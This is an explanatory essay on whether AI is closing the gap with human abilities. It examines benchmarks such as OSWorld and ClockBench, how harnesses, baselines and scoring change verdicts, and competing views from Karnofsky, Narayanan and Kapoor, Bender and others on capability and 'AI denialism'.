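# Whether AI is closing the gap with human abilities, and how to test it

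## What the gap between human and machine ability is

Researchers often measure how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by giving it and people the same tasks. The gap is the difference between their scores. Whether the gap is closing became a public argument in August 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its long-awaited model GPT-5 to mixed reviews. New Scientist took the model's modest gains as a sign of slowing progress, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects such headlines to dispute them. A Bloomberg Government opinion column, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, described a technical plateau.

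Others answered that the doubters were deceiving themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, as saying that people who allege a slowdown because of GPT-5 "are fooling themselves". Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, wrote in Big Think that society as a whole is in the denial stage of grief. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, uses the word "denialism" for press coverage, but the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 rejects the label outright.

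People in this debate were often addressing different questions. Ball's evidence was that leading models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The Bloomberg Government columnist compared GPT-5 with the publicity that preceded it. Neither compared models with humans, so neither settles anything about the gap between them.

### What a claim about the gap has to state

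The claim that AI is nearly as good as people at using a computer is definite only once someone specifies which tasks, which people, which AI system with which tools, what counts as success and at what cost. OSWorld, a test of computer use, shows how much each of these matters.

OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Its 369 tasks involve desktop and web applications, files, and jobs that run across several programs. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a saved snapshot of a simulated computer with the right files and windows open, and a script that inspects the computer afterwards and returns a score. The tasks are verifiable, which means software can check whether they were completed without a human judge. Plenty of paid work has no such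 script. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder successor built around professional workflows, but reports that some occupations are underrepresented because their work is difficult to recreate and score reliably.

The human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI. For OSWorld, the group is computer science students, who solve about 72% of the tasks and take a median of roughly two minutes per task, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The baseline might be higher for experienced office administrators and lower for a random sample of adults.

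A model by itself cannot click on anything. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and sometimes repeated attempts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that trains computer-use systems, describes one in detail. The harness prepares the simulated computer and sends the model the request, the current screenshot and the relevant history. The model picks an action, such as clicking or typing, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task ends or the model reaches the step limit.

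A model's score can vary considerably with the harness. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 64.4% in one harness with a limit of 50 steps and 76.3% in another with a limit of 100. The students scored 72%, so the model is behind or ahead of them depending on which result is used. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also rises with the step limit, from 42.9% with 15 steps to 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

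People and machines also differ in the time and money they need to do a task. Several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, but *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites an earlier study of the original OSWorld tasks in which the machines took longer than people. This may not hold for longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of response times on that test, its model GPT-6 Astra averaged about 40 minutes a task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 72.6% in that simulation, so a buyer would still have to count the time someone spends finding and fixing what it got wrong.

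### Measuring how much of the gap remains

A simple formula puts different benchmarks on one footing:

remaining gap = (human score − machine score) / (human score − chance score)

A machine that does no better than guessing gets 1, or 100%. A machine that matches the human baseline gets 0, and one that beats it gets a negative number.

The chance score matters most in multiple-choice tests. *DynaPix* (2026) includes questions that ask a model to pick out the state of a simulated scene after a given time, from four candidates. Guessing yields 25%. The human majority answer was right 83.3% of the time, and the best model managed 27.3%. Without the correction for chance, the model appears to have about a third of human ability. With it, the remaining gap is 96%, which is to say the model can barely do the task at all. (The human study was small, with three annotators and 59 items of all kinds,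 so the 83.3% is itself rough.)

On OSWorld, the chance score is close to zero because random clicking almost never leaves the computer in the required state. Stanford HAI reports that the best machine score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, and the web edition of its *Technical Performance* (2026) gives the human baseline as 72.35%. The gap therefore fell from about 83% of the human score, (72.35 − 12) / 72.35, to about 8%, (72.35 − 66.3) / 72.35.

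Those figures are out of date. Yutori's copy of the official board as of August 7, 2026 lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system from the firm Intelligence Indeed at 90.2%. The Intelligence Indeed system may also write code to act on the computer. The remaining gap for Fable 5 is about minus 19%.

The date when machines passed people on this leaderboard depends on what counts as a machine. In December 2025, a system that combined two models and chose among ten attempts at each task reached 72.6%, ahead of the students by less than one task. Claude Opus 4.5, in a harness that allowed code, reached 74.5% in February 2026. Models without such help did not pass the students until April. All three dates are defensible, so a writer can choose an early or a late one.

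The human and machine scores also cover different sets of tasks. The human figure comes from the original OSWorld evaluation, while *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the machine scores it cites cover a 361-task version and may rely on different sets of permitted actions, including direct commands in one case. These differences make a quarter-point lead unreliable, though they probably don't account for a fourteen-point lead.

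Passing the human baseline is different from saturating a benchmark, which happens when the best scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates systems. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes one measure of saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues devised. It is exp(−R²), where R is the spread among the top five scores divided by the standard error of that spread. A value near 1 means that the top models are statistically indistinguishable. On the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, the five best models without extra channels score between 75.2% and 86.0%. That spread is several times the sampling error expected on about 360 tasks, so the benchmark still separates these models even though the best of them outscore the students.

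The gap reopens on harder tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that machines had scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026, but the best configuration in the OSWorld 2.0 paper fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Suppose a person gets 99.9% of a task right and a machine gets 99%. The machine makes ten times as many errors, ten in a thousand rather than one. Yet it is only 0.9 percentage points behind, the formula gives a remaining gap of about 0.9%, and most people would say it has caught up.

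On OSWorld, the machine scored 66.3% and the students 72.35%. This six-point difference is much larger than the 0.9-point difference in the first case, but the machine failed only about 1.2 times as often as the students. Someone who cares about the share of work done will worry more about OSWorld, while an employer who has to pay for each mistake should worry more about the first case.

Errors also compound. Suppose a job takes a hundred steps, each must go right, and failures are independent. The chance of finishing without an error is 37% if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable. A commentator quoted by thezvi argued after GPT-5 that many uses won't be practical until AI gains extra "9s of reliability", which are harder to see than raw ability. If he is right, a small rise in a score near the top could matter more in practice than a large rise lower down, even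 though progress could seem to have stalled.

Partial credit has a similar effect. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists a run of GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 by Snorkel AI, a firm that helped to build the test. On the same attempts, Sol scored 62.72% with credit for partly completed tasks and 27.34% when only full completion counted. The higher score is a better guide to whether models are improving because it includes progress on unfinished tasks, but the lower score is closer to what a user would get without checking the model's work.

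### The jagged frontier

Researchers use the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven profile of AI ability, strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. Stanford HAI illustrates this with mathematics and clock reading. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems in natural language within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, which tests the reading of analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time (50.6% elsewhere in Stanford HAI's chapter), against 90.1% for people. When models misread a clock, they were typically off by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

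The olympiad medallist and the best clock reader were different models, which weakens the example a little. A stronger example is a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 it led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between rival models' answers, but it read 8.9% of ClockBench's clocks correctly.

Weak spots can improve quickly, however. At ClockBench's launch in 2025, The Decoder reported a best score of 13.3%, against 89.1% for people. Treating chance as zero, the remaining gap fell from about 85% of the human score to about 44% by March 2026. The March figure may also be out of date. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to read the clocks in computer-generated pictures, which would make little sense if they were wrong half the time. This is only a hint of improvement, because the paper's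 use of these models doesn't measure their accuracy on ClockBench.

Some systems still do poorly on simple visual tasks. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial products could identify the direction of symbols on eye charts, and accuracy depended on both the product and its setting. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right and Gemini 43.0%. Switching to the slower "thinking" mode raised Grok's score from 64.1% to 96.6% but lowered GPT's to 93.3%.

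A single "human level" is also hard to define because "human" refers to different people on different tests. Stanford HAI uses the following figures.

| Test | People behind the baseline | Human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | Computer science students | about 72% | 66.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Expert validators | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | The best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% |
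| LongBench v2 (long documents) | Experts with 15 minutes | 53.7% | 57.7% |

A machine that beat all four baselines would have beaten some students, some scientists, one very good expert and some people in a hurry, so it would be odd to call the result a single "human level". Averaging across tasks doesn't solve this, because the average depends on the mix of tasks. In *DynaPix*, people found the questions about elapsed time easiest and those about events hardest, and for models the order was reversed. A test designer could make either people or models score higher overall by changing the proportions of these questions.

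Narrower claims can be checked. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes the statement that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and parity was measured by how few actions the model needed. A claim of "human parity" without "on the benchmark" would be much larger.

### Whether the gap is closing, and whether people see it correctly

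The argument over GPT-5 conflated two questions. The first is whether the difference between machine and human scores is shrinking when the tasks, the people, the harness, the standard of success and the budget are held fixed. The second is whether the public, the press or the experts judge that trend correctly and, if not, whether they underestimate or overestimate progress.

On OSWorld-Verified, the gap narrowed with GPT-5, the model that critics took for a plateau. The board lists the GTA1 harness twice, both times with a limit of 100 steps. It scored 53.1% with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 63.4% with GPT-5. The remaining gap fell from about 27% to about 12% of the students' score. This comparison relies on single runs and assumes that the harness did not change much between July and October 2025.

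This doesn't show that the critics were in denial. Most of them used GPT-5 as a chatbot, and those who found it little better than its predecessor may have reported their experience accurately. If they made a mistake, it was to infer from that experience that AI progress had stalled in general. Rosenberg's inference from rising scores to collective grief has the same weakness, because test scores don't measure anyone's state of mind. To show that people misjudge progress, a researcher has to ask them what they think machines can do, or will be able to do by a certain date, and compare the answers with measurements. Their motives are a separate question, since someone who is frightened of AI can still be right that a particular benchmark overstates its ability.

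## Three views of whether the gap is closing

People who agree on every OSWorld score can still disagree about whether machines are catching up with humans. Most hold one of three views. The closing view is that the gap is narrowing quickly across most cognitive work. The tests-only view is that the gap is narrowing on tasks someone can score and much less on real work. The misleading-comparison view is that ranking machines against people is the wrong exercise and mainly helps the companies that sell the machines.

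### The closing view

In a January 2025 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, argued that the gap is closing. Researchers could once list tasks that almost anyone could do and machines could not, and the list would hold for years. Machines took from 2000 to 2017 to match people on a standard test of speech recognition. Winograd schemas, short sentences with an ambiguity that people resolve through common sense, remained difficult for machines from about 2010 to 2022. Karnofsky argues that it is now very hard to draw up such a list with any confidence.

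His evidence is partly that AI now beats harder tests sooner, but the failed predictions are stronger evidence. The researchers who created MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, expected that AI would need new kinds of breakthroughs to reach human level on it. Scores soon rose faster than the boldest forecasts in a prediction contest, with only minor changes to how developers trained and set up their systems. A technology entrepreneur offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to pass his test of long-term reasoning, and someone claimed the money two days later. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029. He conceded three months later, because GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

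Karnofsky concludes that if a person, even an expert, can do a definable task through a computer, the odds are good that AI may be able to do it in the coming years. His conclusion assumes that today's weaknesses are a poor guide to tomorrow's. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues for this assumption. It says that naive extrapolation from earlier systems would have missed many of the abilities AI had by 2025, so we should expect a similar difference over the next decade. The essay criticizes economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add 0.7% to economic output over ten years as relying too heavily on what current models can do.

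Karnofsky's list contains only predictions that failed. A challenge that AI meets in two days attracts more attention than one it still hasn't met, so we can't use the list to estimate how often such predictions fail. The MATH example is better evidence because the forecasters registered their numbers in advance, but it is only one contest.

Karnofsky himself concedes that designers tend to choose tests that are neither easy nor impossible for existing systems, so the tests will tend to show progress even if machines still lack much of the human ability in question. He acknowledges that the human score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, came from two people, and that ten of the 21 benchmarks in the edition of Stanford's AI Index he used had no human baseline. Machines were at or near human level on eight of the others and clearly behind on three. He also lists some strange failures,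 such as a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further. He wrote in May that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years, and possibly sooner (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). If AI advances as much as he expects, Clark argues, society can't treat it as a normal technology, and people who dismiss it are "retreating from the present". His company sells AI models, which is a reason to discount his optimism about them, but he also thinks a coordinated global slowdown would probably be a good thing, a view that does little to promote its products.

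The view that the gap is closing would lose support if several generations of models, despite serious effort by developers, kept failing at a clearly specified digital task that ordinary professionals do well. Reading analog clocks looked like a candidate in 2025, but the remaining gap roughly halved by March 2026. Clark's version is easier to test because it has a deadline. If nothing of the kind he describes exists by mid-2028, he was wrong about the pace.

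### The tests-only view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out their position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI is improving rapidly on tests and deny that this says much about work. Together with their later writing, the essay gives an argument with four premises:

1. AI methods, the products that developers build with them, and people's adoption of those products all advance at different speeds.
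2. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, and the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.
3. Useful automation requires reliability, which has improved much less than capability.
4. Much of a job consists of deciding what to do and taking responsibility for the result, and better models alone won't remove that part.

They illustrate the benchmark premise with law. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Sorting legal requests by area of law is also easy to test, because there are right answers. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but this ability is hard to test because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers intend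 it to measure.

Narayanan developed the reliability premise in a July 2026 keynote, which the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Suppose an AI agent is 70% accurate. It might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case an employer can safely give it the tasks it can do. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

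The team therefore measured reliability separately, testing whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes in their surroundings, know when they have failed, and avoid irreversible failures. Across models released by three leading companies over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. As with accuracy, a gain of that size matters much more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

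The premise about deciding and taking responsibility comes from *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), which describes knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers, "decide", "execute" and "deliver". In software, engineers decide what customers need, write and debug the code, and then test, integrate, maintain and take responsibility for it. In his keynote, Narayanan estimates that the coding layer is perhaps a third of the work. If that's right, and the other layers take as long as before, making coding instantaneous would let an engineer do only about 50% more work.

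This is probably the weakest premise of the four, because it combines two kinds of obstacle. Drafting a specification and testing code are skills that a better model could learn. But a customer also wants someone to blame or sue, and no gain in skill provides that. Only this second obstacle, accountability, would clearly remain as models improve, and it isn't really a gap in ability.

In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reaches a similar position by looking at benchmarks. He points out that most of them use well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. At work, one task often depends on another and on other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job went well. These complications matter more as tasks stretch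 from hours to weeks, so he expects the abilities we can measure to diverge further from the ones we care about.

Lee adds that we also struggle to judge human workers in these situations. That weakens the tests-only view a little, because if nobody can grade the work, nobody can show that machines are far behind people at it either.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing. Narayanan told Mounk that "we're not AI skeptics" and compared AI to electricity. He also conceded, in an interview with Mounk that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, that AI will do any task in the economy that someone can specify precisely enough. Karnofsky said only that the odds of this were good. The two sides therefore roughly agree about specifiable tasks, but disagree about how much human work will be left once machines can do all of them. Narayanan thinks jobs will consist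 of the remaining work, which partly involves figuring out what to do next.

He also concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, could break with the past and make his framework obsolete. He doubts that it would suddenly put everyone out of work, since drug trials, regulation and the reorganisation of firms would still take years. Some critics think the framework understates AI's impact even without such a break. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use them to play down what is coming.

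To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that could be proved wrong. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay says AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both. A clear win for AI would count against that view, but on their account, getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity wouldn't settle the persuasion question, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

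Employment is a worse test, although Narayanan relies on it. He said in the keynote that machine translation was almost at human parity nearly a decade ago and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. (The 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, so the pair's account has shifted.) If he is right, employment can stay stable even when there is almost no gap in ability, so stable employment among software engineers doesn't show that a gap remains there.

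A more direct test is what Narayanan and Kapoor call open-world evaluation. In one project, they give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that a human team has already worked on but not yet published, so that the agents can't find the answer online. The human team then judges the results. If agents regularly satisfied such judges, it would be hard to dismiss them as merely good at exams. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Its evidence is early and comes from only two case studies, and the "yet" in its title leaves open the possibility that agents will be able to do such research later.

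### The stronger claim that current methods will fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the obstacles lie outside the model, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think they lie inside it. Marcus and LeCun both hold that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, won't reach human ability however much developers scale them up. Marcus's main reason is that they generalise badly to cases unlike those in their training data, and LeCun's is that they lack an adequate model of the physical world.

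Karnofsky cites Melanie Mitchell's criticism of a successor to the Winograd test. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell gives a version of the argument that starts from the jagged frontier. A person who has one skill often has similar ones, but this is often not true of AI. Mitchell attributes the difference to the intrinsic limits of networks that learn by mimicking human language. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If this is correct, developers can train models to pass each new test while unfamiliar tasks remain hard for them.

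The MATH paper also predicted that the existing approach would fall short. It didn't, which is awkward for this position. Marcus or LeCun could reply that developers have since made additions, such as tools and training in step-by-step reasoning, so today's systems are no longer the ones they criticised. That may be fair, but if they can attribute every success to a new method, their claim about "current methods" can't be tested. They would need to say in advance which changes count as new methods.

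Mitchell accepts that AI is excellent at solving some problems. A system still built mainly on a language model would count against the strong claim if people could trust it on unfamiliar tasks because it did well on related ones. Narayanan has some sympathy with the claim. He suspects that models lack the internal representations that underlie human creativity, but he calls this a hypothesis that needs testing.

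### The misleading-comparison view

Marcus thinks that language models can be meaningfully compared with people and that the models do worse. The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna and whom commentators often group with Marcus, thinks the comparison itself is badly conceived. In 2015 Marcus wrote that "the brain is a biological computer", which Bender (2026) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence* as an example of a metaphor that many people now mistake for a fact.

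Bender's argument starts with the word "AI". John McCarthy coined the term for a 1950s grant proposal, and she says it was a marketing term even then. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. In her account these are separate systems, and grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. Human "intelligence" is no better defined, so a comparison between the two lacks a clear definition of either.

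A benchmark score measures how a system did on a finite set of questions. Bender argues that to infer a general capability from it, such as reasoning, we would need a theory of how the system produces right answers more often than chance. Without one, the model may only be producing likely sequences of words, and the testers may be reading reasoning into them. Companies nevertheless advertise that their systems have met or exceeded human performance. Bender concludes that these claims are unsupported and serve as marketing.

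The point about the word "AI" is a good objection to loose talk of what "AI" can do. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about a named model on a named test, and a single language model can now write code, translate and operate a computer. The demand for a theory is a better objection, but it may also rule out tests we already accept. Universities admit students on exam results without a theory of how brains produce the answers. Bender could reply that we have long experience of what exam results predict about people and very little such experience with machines. That seems largely right, but researchers can fill this gap in the evidence.

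In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), Lucy Suchman, who studies technology and society, asks how people who disagree about AI came to treat it as a single thing. She argues that this idea helps to attract investment and that controversy reinforces it. Critics who call AI dangerous or overrated risk strengthening the idea unless they also challenge it. By this argument, Karnofsky and Narayanan both make the mistake of treating AI as one thing. Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques exist and are spreading, but she wants researchers to examine where particular ones operate, whose interests are at stake and what effects they have. Evidence that the test scores are well founded would greatly weaken Bender's objection but not Suchman's.

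*Creating certainty where there is none*, an analysis of public statements by influential technology commentators, combines the two complaints. It argues that talk about AI sets up "false equivalences" between human and artificial intelligence, hides the role of the people who develop AI, and supports particular political interests.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to the comparison for nearly the opposite reason to Bender's. They think benchmarks have been effective, but worry about what they steer developers towards. Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. This encourages developers to build substitutes for people, which could widen inequality and leave humanity disempowered. They want researchers to ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI than without one.

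The answer may not track the AI's own score. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others which found that maximising an AI's accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a more complex model will behave. They propose an experiment with real problems from open-source software projects and four conditions:

- a person working alone
- an AI working alone
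- a person and an AI working together in real time
- a person and an AI working asynchronously

Researchers would record how many problems each solved, the quality of the code and the time taken. They would also check whether people accepted and rejected the AI's suggestions at the right moments, and whether their own programming had improved when they worked without it.

The design includes a person alone and an AI alone, so it would also measure the ordinary gap. This fits the paper's main concession that standalone tests are still useful as a fast, cheap screen. Team tests cost more, and their results vary with the people who take part, so the paper reserves full trials for systems close to deployment. For earlier rounds it suggests simulated users, though these probably understate human fatigue, emotion and bias.

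A different finding would count against each of the three critiques. Bender has in effect said that hers would be weakened by a theory that explains why a model gets answers right, because such a theory would justify inferring a capability from the model's scores. The critique by Kulveit and colleagues would be harder to defend if AI alone regularly beat AI plus a person in ordinary work, since team tests would then favour the weaker arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has already happened in chess, where the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Elsewhere the results are mixed. In one study the paper cites, people with AI appraised systematic reviews more accurately than people or AI did alone. In another, adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination and trust.

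It is hard to see how a test score could count against Suchman's view, because she objects to a category. Evidence that the category is useful would come closest, for example if one overall score could predict how very different systems would perform in hospitals, courts and call centres.

### The factual questions that divide the views

AI is beating new benchmarks faster and faster, which Karnofsky takes as a sign that AI progress is accelerating. Narayanan and Kapoor compare each beaten benchmark to a false summit, where climbers reach what looked like the top and see a higher peak behind it. They think the sensible response is to design a harder test, even if that invites accusations of moving the goalposts. Both views fit the trend, and deciding between them requires a measure of progress that stays the same when one test replaces another.

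**Fairness of the comparison.** The choice of human baseline matters most to the view that the gap is closing, which relies on machines having outscored people on many tests. A carelessly measured human score would also support Bender's suspicion that claims of machines outscoring people are marketing.

The closing and tests-only views disagree most directly about whether benchmark gains show up when professionals use the same systems in their jobs. If they reliably do, the distinction between methods and applications matters much less than Narayanan and Kapoor think. In 2025, they judged that trials of AI in professional work generally showed modest benefits and that AI was mostly helping workers rather than replacing them. Models have improved a good deal since then, so newer trials should carry more weight.

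**Accuracy of perception.** All three camps think that somebody is misjudging AI. Clark means those who dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the AI community consistently overestimates real-world impact because it relies on benchmarks. Bender points to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that simulated conversation using a few simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?". These charges are compatible, because the same person can overrate AI at one task and underrate it at another. A programmer might overrate AI's ability to practise law because they have seen only its exam results, and underrate its ability to write code because they last tried it two years ago.

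## What public fear and dismissal of AI are said to show

Louis Rosenberg accused people who doubt AI of denial in *The rise of AI denialism*, published in Big Think in December 2025, and again in a version for VentureBeat. If he is right, public scorn for AI is evidence about human psychology and very little evidence about whether the gap is closing.

### Rosenberg's argument

Rosenberg writes that AI is, by any objective measure, far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier, and that it is still improving at a surprising pace. His newest example is Google's Gemini 3. He adds that McKinsey reported 20% of organisations getting tangible value from generative AI, and that in a Deloitte survey 85% had raised their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it again in 2026.

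Rosenberg thinks GPT-5's poor reviews came mostly from casual users who judged it by its surface flaws. Pundits and influencers then talked of stalling progress, a bubble and "slop", and he thinks the public believed them.

Since public opinion contradicts the evidence, Rosenberg looks for another explanation for it and settles on grief. In the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model, people facing a loss go through denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Rosenberg thinks society has entered denial because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy", their position as the most intelligent beings on the planet. In his view, talk of a bubble is a defence mechanism, and so is the insistence that creativity and emotional intelligence will always be beyond machines, a claim for which he sees little evidence.

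He also thinks denial is dangerous. AI agents with friendly human faces may soon read our emotions and tailor their persuasion to each of us, and people who expect just another tech cycle won't prepare for that.

Rosenberg's claims about AI capability are well supported, at least on tests like OSWorld, where scores kept rising while critics saw a plateau. The investment figures are weaker evidence, because investment also rises in a bubble. To describe public opinion, he relies on what pundits write, which is poor evidence of what most people believe. He also attributes dismissal of AI to grief without ruling out simpler explanations, such as disappointment with GPT-5.

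### The replies

Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, complains that Rosenberg argues with unnamed "pundits", "influencers" and "voices". Readers can't check what these people said or their reasons. Her larger objection is to the label of denialism, which implies that critics are afraid, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She says none of this is true, and that critics have considered and refused the premise that AI is a single, promising and inevitable thing. Her examples include activists who organise against huge data centres, labour organisers who fight the devaluing of people's work, and artists who object to the theft of their work.

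Bender makes a similar complaint about Ethan Mollick, a business school professor. He said on a podcast that critics who dismiss AI as a scam are leaving the conversation about how to limit its harms, and he asked them to put AI through really hard tests. Bender declines because she doesn't think beta testing for technology companies is her job. She would rather help people decide whether to use their products, and help shape the rules on data and labour.

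This is a good answer to the charge that critics have opted out. But "none of that is true" is as sweeping as anything in Rosenberg's essay, and Bender has no more evidence than Rosenberg about the minds of AI's opponents in general. Declining to test also limits what critics can claim. They can oppose automation, as a union might, without knowing how good the machine is, but they need to know that before saying it can't do the job.

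Richard Stevens, a lawyer, makes a narrower point in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He uses several dictionaries to define denialism as the systematic rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof. Someone who claimed that AI systems never improve would qualify, but most critics don't claim that. Stevens accuses Rosenberg of sliding from denialism to denial, a common psychological response to something uncomfortable. Disagreement alone isn't evidence of either. He calls the label "poisoning the well" because it prejudices readers against the critics before anyone has addressed their arguments.

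### What Rosenberg could answer

The missing names are easy to supply. Mounk names Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in The New Yorker and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. He also argues with what the dismissive articles claim, and sorts them into three kinds:

- Some articles portray AI as incompetent. Mounk replies that it now rivals all but the most gifted people in most fields, and that its remaining failures are a poor reason to dismiss it.
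- Others call it a "stochastic parrot", which strings together likely words without understanding them. Mounk answers that work done in seconds will change the world however the machine does it, and that human thought may also rest on matching patterns.
- The rest predict little economic effect. Mounk points out that firms need time to reorganise around a new technology, and that the internet transformed the economy despite the dot-com crash.

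Mounk's version of the charge is better than Rosenberg's because a critic can answer these arguments. Mounk's label is still too broad. It fits best when someone insists that AI can't do things it does routinely. Tolentino's worry that chatbots make people lonelier and more dependent would be just as reasonable if she used one every day. A forecast of slow economic change isn't denial either, since Narayanan and Kapoor make one while accepting that AI is improving rapidly.

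Rosenberg could also say that "booster" is a strange description of him, because he has warned about superintelligence for more than a decade. In a public debate at the Augmented World Expo in 2026, he argued against AI alongside the host of Voices of VR (2026), who has compiled more than 30,000 words of sceptical arguments.

His best answer would probably be to drop the psychology. He could argue that AI is improving, that many people think it isn't, and that they are therefore preparing for the wrong dangers, without making any claim about grief. The notes to his interview on the podcast Education Futures come close to this argument, with the complaint that we are regulating yesterday's risks, as we did with social media. The argument requires evidence of what people believe, which is much easier to get than evidence of why they believe it.

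### Four attitudes that look alike

A person who says "it's all hype" may be frightened, unimpressed or angry about something else. Keren Shahar, who teaches people to use generative AI, describes the frightened kind in Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI*. A chief executive discusses AI calmly until he suddenly grasps what it can do. Then he calls it a toy and says he tried it yesterday and it wrote nonsense. Shahar attributes this to motivated reasoning, which means using one's intelligence to defend a conclusion one already wants, and she thinks clever people are especially good at it. In her account, they are protecting their identity more than their income. An artist told her it felt as though someone had broken into his studio and touched his brushes without stealing anything.

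Some people recognise a version of this in themselves. Frost writes in *Grief in the AI Age* that AI set off a real grief response in many people, including him. So some people very likely do dismiss AI out of fear, but these accounts don't show how common this is. Shahar reports on people she happened to meet, and she mentions "recent research" without naming a study.

The table separates this attitude from three others.

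| Attitude | Opinion of AI's ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear with belief in capability | High | Rosenberg, who feels AI is getting too smart too fast |
| Dismissal that hides fear | Low in public, higher in private | Shahar's chief executive, if she read him correctly |
| Dismissal without fear | Low | A user who tried GPT-5, found it no better and lost interest |
| Opposition that depends on neither | Any | An activist who objects to a data centre's use of land and power |

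Only the chief executive is in denial in Rosenberg's sense. The disappointed user may be wrong about AI, but a better demonstration would probably change his mind. The activist's objection doesn't depend on what AI can do, so a better demonstration wouldn't change it.

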